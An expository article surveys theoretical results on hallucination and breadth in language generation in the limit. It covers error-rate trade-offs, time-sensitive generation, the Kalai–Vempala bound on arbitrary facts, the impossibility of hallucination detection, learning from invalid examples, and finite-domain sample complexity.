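In the standard game, an eventually valid generator can already reach density 1/2 on every countable collection, and no number of errors can raise that limit. Errors can help only if something else about the game changes.

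*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) allows uncountable collections of languages, which have too many members for even an infinite list to include them all. An algorithm β-generates from a collection if, in the long run, at most a fraction β of its outputs are not new, valid strings. When β = 0, the algorithm may still make infinitely many errors, as long as their share of its outputs tends to zero.

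Even this small allowance makes a difference. Take an infinite tree in which every node has two children and a node at depth d holds d strings. Each path down from the root gives one language, made up of all the strings along it. When the adversary shows one string from a node, the others at that node are safe to output. The generator has to guess which child comes next only when the adversary has shown every string at a node, and the adversary can then choose the other child. This happens infinitely often, so no generator is eventually valid. But deeper nodes hold more strings and take longer to use up. After 5,050 steps the adversary can have used up at most 100 nodes, so fewer than 2 per cent of the outputs are wrong, and the percentage tends to zero.

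Panigrahi and colleagues show that no single error rate is achievable for every collection. For every β above zero, some collection allows an error rate of β but no lower. For the collection of all infinite sets of positive integers, an adversary can prevent a generator from ever producing a correct new string.

Allowing a generator more errors does not always make more breadth possible. On one collection, a generator can be eventually valid, but its outputs have density zero, and the density stays zero even if the generator is allowed to be wrong all the time (Theorem 1.4). For any density α between 0 and 1/2 and any error rate β above zero, there is a collection on which a generator can achieve both, but no generator can achieve a lower error rate, even if it gives up all breadth, or a higher density, even with unlimited errors (Theorem 1.5). These collections were built to have particular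 limits, and the theorems do not provide a formula for the trade-off on a given collection.

Strauss and colleagues keep the collections countable but let the adversary withhold part of K forever. If the adversary reveals a subset with density α in K, the highest density an eventually valid generator can guarantee is α/2, which Kleinberg and Wei had shown to be achievable. A generator that may keep making errors at a vanishing rate can guarantee at least 1 - α. When the adversary reveals a tenth of the language, allowing these errors raises the guaranteed density from 5 per cent to at least 90 per cent.

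The gain comes from the generator's ability to try, at increasingly rare steps, the next unused string in the whole domain, valid or not. It eventually tries every string that the adversary withholds, and the share of its outputs that are invalid tends to zero. This does not help in the standard game, where the adversary withholds nothing, and the guarantee there remains 1/2.

Such exploration can be extremely slow, and ordinary density does not account for delays. Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026) add deadlines in *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*, counting the i-th string of K only if the generator outputs it by step D(i). They prove that for some countable collections, every eventually valid generator has density zero under this measure, no matter how late the deadlines are (Theorem 1).

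The rays show how this can happen if we order the integers as 0, -1, 1, -2, -3, 2, -4, -5, -6, 3 and so on, with non-negative integers becoming ever rarer. Suppose the target is Z and the adversary starts with 0, 1, 2, .... An eventually valid generator must at some point stop producing negative integers, because the target may be R_0. The adversary waits until the deadlines for a long initial part of the order have passed. Nearly all the integers in that part are negative, and the generator has produced hardly any of them. The adversary then shows -1 and does the same with R_1, and so on. Later deadlines do not help, because the adversary can wait longer.

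A generator can keep up with the deadlines by occasionally trying negative integers. Those attempts are errors if the target is R_0, but they can be rare. If D(i) = i², the deadlines for the first 1,000 strings have passed by step 1,000,000, so the generator needs on the order of 1,000 attempts by then, an error rate of about 0.1 per cent. In general, the critical rate at step t is about D⁻¹(t)/t, where D⁻¹(t) is the number of strings whose deadlines have passed. Ganju and colleagues prove that a generator whose error rate shrinks faster than this can be held to density zero, while a randomised generator whose rate shrinks more slowly can reach the full 1/2 (Lemma 1 and Theorem 3). If the deadlines grow only in proportion to i, the critical rate does not shrink, so no generator with a vanishing error rate can guarantee any positive density.

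This result, in which coverage jumps from nothing to the maximum as the error rate passes a critical level, is the closest anyone has come to the frontier that Kalavasis and colleagues asked about. But they asked about random examples and the probability mass that one trained generator misses, whereas the later papers let an adversary choose the stream of examples and count strings over a whole run. The original question also needs to be stated more precisely, because a generator that only repeats its training examples never hallucinates, and the mass it misses tends to zero as the sample grows. The intended trade-off must therefore concern unseen strings or a fixed sample size, and for those the frontier is still unknown.

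## What the theorem says about hallucination in large language models

Kalavasis and colleagues sum up their theorem by saying that a language model that generates with breadth "must hallucinate". The theorem does not show that hallucination is inevitable, because a model can generate without breadth. On an unidentifiable collection, every training algorithm fails for at least one target, either by producing invalid strings or by missing valid ones. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm eventually avoids invalid strings on every countable collection.

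The theorem is also about training algorithms, so an individual model can still achieve exact breadth by luck. For example, a program that always generates from R_3, whatever examples it sees, has exact breadth if the target is R_3 but fails on the other targets.

### How much hallucination the theorem requires

Most language models give every token a nonzero probability, so they can produce every possible string. Such a model has breadth and hallucinates, however well its developers trained it. This follows from the definitions, without the theorem. Kalai and Vempala (2023) make the same observation in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* and add that hallucinations will be rare if their total probability is small.

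Many systems cut off unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. If four tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3, 0.06 and 0.04, top-p sampling with p = 0.9 keeps only the first two. The model then can't produce any string, valid or invalid, that needs one of the other two tokens at that point. The theorem covers these methods too, so on an unidentifiable collection, no cut-off rule can remove exactly the invalid strings for every target.

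The failure can still be very small. On the list Z, R_0, R_1, ..., a generator that always uses the shortest ray containing all its examples lacks breadth if the target is Z. But if the examples are independent random draws, the next example is no more likely than any earlier one to be the smallest of them all, so after n examples it falls below all the earlier ones with probability at most 1/(n + 1). After 999 examples, the integers the generator cannot produce have, on average, at most 0.1 per cent of the target's probability.

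A generator may eventually stop hallucinating without its user ever being able to tell that it has. Mansouri, Pour and colleagues (2026), in *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation*, call a collection certifiable if the learner can always reach a point where its outputs are valid for every candidate that fits the examples. The list of rays is certifiable after one example, but the collection of arithmetic progressions with stray integers is not certifiable, because no unseen integer ever belongs to every candidate that fits the examples. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm eventually generates correctly from this collection, but its user could never know when to stop training.

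Kalavasis and colleagues use the word "hallucination" more narrowly in their introduction than in their mathematics. In the introduction, it means plausible but false text of unclear origin, such as a wrong birth date for Barack Obama. They exclude errors copied from the training data, such as "The Earth is flat", and miscalculations, such as "1 + 1 = 3". In the mathematical model, every training example is valid, so there are no errors to copy. But a miscalculation and an invented date both count as hallucinations, because both are strings outside K.

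Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas also remark that most of their results extend to prompts. This matters because people usually ask a deployed model questions, many of which have only one right answer. For such questions, breadth depends mainly on how many the model can answer. A model that replies "I don't know" to a question it could have answered correctly gives up some breadth to stay consistent.

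### Facts that appear only once

Unlike the theorem, Kalai and Vempala's result gives a minimum rate of hallucination. It concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. They assume that the training data contain no errors and that each of the n training documents states at most one such fact. With probability at least 99 per cent over the choice of training data,

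hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300·F/H − 7/√n.

Here M is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by n. F is the number of true facts, and H is the number of plausible falsehoods of the same kind.

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days when they forecast a 30 per cent chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala apply the same idea to the statements a model generates. If we group statements by how likely the model is to generate them, the average probability in each group should match how often those statements occur in real text.

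The bound relies on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a distribution a sample misses. If 20 per cent of the training documents contain a fact that appears nowhere else in the data, then about 20 per cent of new documents will contain facts that are missing from the training data. A calibrated model must therefore give unseen statements a total probability of about 20 per cent. Nearly all unseen statements are false, and the model cannot distinguish them from the true ones, so most of that probability goes to falsehoods.

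If M is 20 per cent, there is no miscalibration and n = 1,000,000, the last term is 0.7 percentage points. The bound is then 19.3 per cent minus the F/H term. With a million falsehoods for every fact, the F/H term is only 0.03 points. For birthdays, there are only 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the F/H term is about 82 points. This puts the bound below zero, where it is useless.

The bound also assumes that no unseen statement stands out as more likely than the others. *Innovation* (2026) notes that, without the part of this assumption about probabilities, the error term grows with the training set size n until the bound becomes empty.

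Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. A model that only repeated its training data would never hallucinate, but in this example its miscalibration would be about 20 per cent, which cancels the bound. Post-training, the training after the first stage, can also reduce hallucination while making calibration worse. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam before reinforcement learning and less well calibrated after it, although the exam tested a simpler kind of calibration than the one in the bound.

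For a fixed, finite set of facts, the bound weakens as the training data grow, because fewer facts remain unseen. The theorem of Kalavasis and colleagues holds for any amount of training data but gives no rate, and neither result implies the other.

### A function chosen to defeat the model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, represent the world as a function f that gives the one correct output for every input. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gives the wrong output for at least one input.

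To show this, they number all the training stages of all the models in a computable list. They then choose f so that its output on the first input differs from the first stage's, its output on the second input differs from the second stage's, and so on. Every stage is therefore wrong about at least one input. A variant of the argument makes every stage wrong about infinitely many inputs.

Kalavasis and colleagues object that this definition treats any failure to identify f as hallucination, which makes impossibility much easier to prove. For example, a learner that has seen the beginning of a sequence of zeros and ones cannot be sure of predicting the next digit if either may follow. Kalavasis and colleagues also describe the family of functions as uncountable. This is a mistake, because Xu and colleagues consider only functions that a program can compute, and there are only countably many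 programs. But the main objection stands, because under this definition even the answer "I don't know" is a hallucination unless f gives that answer.

The function f is also constructed specifically to make the models in question fail, and may be very unlike the questions people ask. Even infinitely many wrong answers need not matter much if the inputs that cause them are rare enough. The 2025 paper *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* takes this position in its title.

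### Guessing and abstaining

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have been through the first stage of training but not post-training. Their counterexample for other systems is a program that uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator to answer the questions it can, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. This program would never hallucinate, which is compatible with the theorem because it has very little breadth.

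"Why Language Models Hallucinate" extends the earlier bound to questions, including questions about birthdays, and to models that can abstain. If 20 per cent of the training examples concern a person whose birthday appears only once, a calibrated model trained on a million examples must be wrong at least 7.7 per cent of the time. With ten billion examples, the minimum rises to 19.3 per cent because the sampling error is smaller.

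Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist after post-training because of how developers grade models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Under that grading, a guess made with 30 per cent confidence has an expected score of 0.3 points, while abstaining scores zero. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If t is 90 per cent, a wrong answer loses nine points, and the same guess has an expected score of −6.

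This explanation concerns incentives, which play no part in the theorem. Their summary of the theorem is also too broad. The theorem shows only that no training algorithm can avoid both hallucination and mode collapse for every target, but they write that, for broad classes of languages, any model that generalises beyond its training data will either hallucinate or suffer mode collapse. They credit this to both Kalavasis and colleagues and Kleinberg and Mullainathan, although Kleinberg and Mullainathan had left the question open.

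### Learning from invalid examples

The theorem assumes that the learner sees only valid strings. In Gold's version where the learner also sees invalid strings, each labelled as such, it can identify any countable collection by naming the first candidate that agrees with every label so far.

Kalavasis and colleagues prove that, with random labelled examples, there is a learner whose error falls at the exponential rate e^(-n), rather than only almost exponentially, because the learner can use the labels to estimate how large its batches should be. Once it has identified K, it can generate with exact breadth.

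Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas take this as evidence that language models need human feedback after pretraining. But the proof requires much more than developers can supply, since every label must be correct and every string in the domain, valid or invalid, must have a positive probability of appearing.

On the list Z, R_0, R_1, ..., the learner needs only one invalid example. If the target is R_3 and the learner learns that -100 is invalid, it can rule out Z, and identifying the ray is then easy. Until then, it can safely keep naming Z, but only because an invalid example is certain to arrive if the target is a ray. If the feedback might never include one, the learner faces the same problem as in Gold's original game.

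Other collections need particular labels. For example, if the collection consists of Z and every set that lacks exactly one integer, and the target is every integer except 7, only the label for 7 can rule out Z. Human raters check a limited number of answers, make mistakes, and often say only which of two answers they prefer. The theorem therefore supports the modest conclusion that information about invalid strings can remove an obstacle that valid strings alone cannot. It does not show that current post-training methods provide enough of this information.

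Xu and colleagues' models fail even though they are given the correct output for every input. This does not contradict Gold's result, because his learner needs a list of candidates that it can check one by one, and no program can list exactly the programs that give an answer for every input.

Mansouri and colleagues study another kind of feedback, in which the learner can ask whether strings it chooses are valid. They find that, with this feedback, requiring the generator to settle on a fixed set of outputs is no longer a restriction, but requiring it to certify those outputs still is.

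### Detecting hallucinations

Invalid examples also matter for a program that only has to check another model. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) treats the model as a fixed set G of possible outputs. The program receives valid examples from K and can check whether any given string belongs to G. It must eventually decide correctly whether all of G lies inside K.

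"(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models" proves that a detector given only examples from the target language can learn whether a model hallucinates exactly when the collection of possible targets is identifiable in the limit. Suppose the model's set of outputs, G, is the set of all integers, Z. The model never hallucinates if the target is Z, but it does if the target is a ray such as {i, i+1, i+2, ...}, because G contains integers outside the ray. A detector that could always distinguish these two cases would solve the identification problem that Gold's learner cannot.

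More generally, a learner can use a detector to identify K by testing each candidate as if it were a model. The examples eventually rule out every candidate listed before K that lacks part of K, and the detector eventually rules out those that contain all of K and something more. After that, the first candidate to pass both tests is K.

Detecting hallucination is always possible when the detector receives correct labels for the whole domain. The detector checks whether G contains any string labelled invalid. If G does contain an invalid string, the detector eventually sees that string's label and reports hallucination; otherwise it never does. Karbasi and colleagues leave open what happens when some labels are wrong.

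The impossibility result of Karbasi and colleagues is about deciding whether a model hallucinates at all, and a single invalid string is enough to change the verdict. It does not rule out a detector that catches most false answers. Kalai and Vempala cite several studies that found signs of hallucination in a model's internal states, its token probabilities or its answers to follow-up questions. Karbasi and colleagues suggest a less strict goal for future work, deciding whether the density of hallucinations exceeds some threshold.

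### Finite collections and finite domains

An obvious objection is that nothing in practice is infinite. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^4,699 texts of exactly 1,000 tokens, so the number of possible languages made from these texts is also finite. Gold showed that every finite collection of languages is identifiable, and Kalavasis and colleagues show that the error then falls exponentially. The theorem does not apply to finite collections, even if the languages in them are infinite.

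A finite collection can still require an impractical number of examples. In *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit*, Butoi and Cotterell (2026) study how many distinct examples are enough for valid generation, without requiring breadth. For three regular languages over two letters, each recognised by a ten-state machine, their general guarantee needs 2^1000 examples.

For context-free languages, no program can compute a limit on the number of examples a learner needs, even when the collection is finite. Earlier work by Arenas and colleagues shows how to write two grammars that share exactly 2^t strings, where t is the number of steps a given program takes to stop. If an adversary shows all the shared strings first, the learner cannot tell which language is the target, and no unseen string belongs to both. A computable limit on the number of examples would therefore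 limit t, and so make it possible to decide whether any program stops.

These guarantees cover the worst case and allow no errors once the learner has seen enough examples. Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis (2026), in *PAC Learning to Sample*, allow small errors instead. In their model, the strings have a fixed length, and the examples are independent, uniform draws from the valid strings. With high probability, the learner must produce a generator whose total variation distance from this uniform distribution is at most ε. If ε is 1 per cent, at most 1 per cent of the outputs are invalid, and the generator misses at most 1 per cent of the valid strings. It can therefore be approximately consistent and have approximate breadth at once.

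The number of examples needed grows with the collection's VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of strings that the candidates can divide into valid and invalid in every possible way. Rays have a VC dimension of 1, because no ray contains the smaller of two integers but not the larger, so a few examples are enough. The birthdays of a million people have a VC dimension of at least a million, because a claim about one person can be true or false regardless of the claims about everyone else. A learner may need to see a large share of such facts, which fits Kalai and Vempala's result.

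Finding a good generator may also take too long. Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis construct a collection of candidate languages for which several related tasks are easy, including finding a language that fits labelled examples and sampling from a known language. But under a standard kind of cryptographic assumption, no fast algorithm can learn to sample from an unknown language in the collection. For finite domains, the main obstacles are therefore the amount of data and computing time needed, which the theorem does not cover.

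### Errors and diversity in real models

Kalai and colleagues illustrate their argument with a few trials from May 2025. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a wrong title for his dissertation. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, whereas the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 counted correctly.

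These trials are too few to give an error rate, and the models are no longer current. The theorem does not predict the errors. The wrong letter counts are miscalculations, which Kalavasis and colleagues do not regard as hallucinations. The wrong dates and titles are closer to what they mean by the term, but a model could have avoided them by saying "I don't know", with some loss of breadth.

Allen-Zhu and Li tested the accuracy and diversity of GPT models on text from artificial context-free grammars. Kalavasis and colleagues see the results as an encouraging sign that real models can combine imperfect consistency with imperfect breadth, which the theorem allows.

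The theorem also would not explain why a model gave less varied answers after training on human preferences. Such training can make an answer much rarer without making it impossible, and an answer is missing in the theorem's sense only if the model can never give it. An answer with a probability of one in a million has about a 0.1 per cent chance of appearing in a thousand samples, so a test of that size could hardly distinguish it from an answer that the model cannot give.
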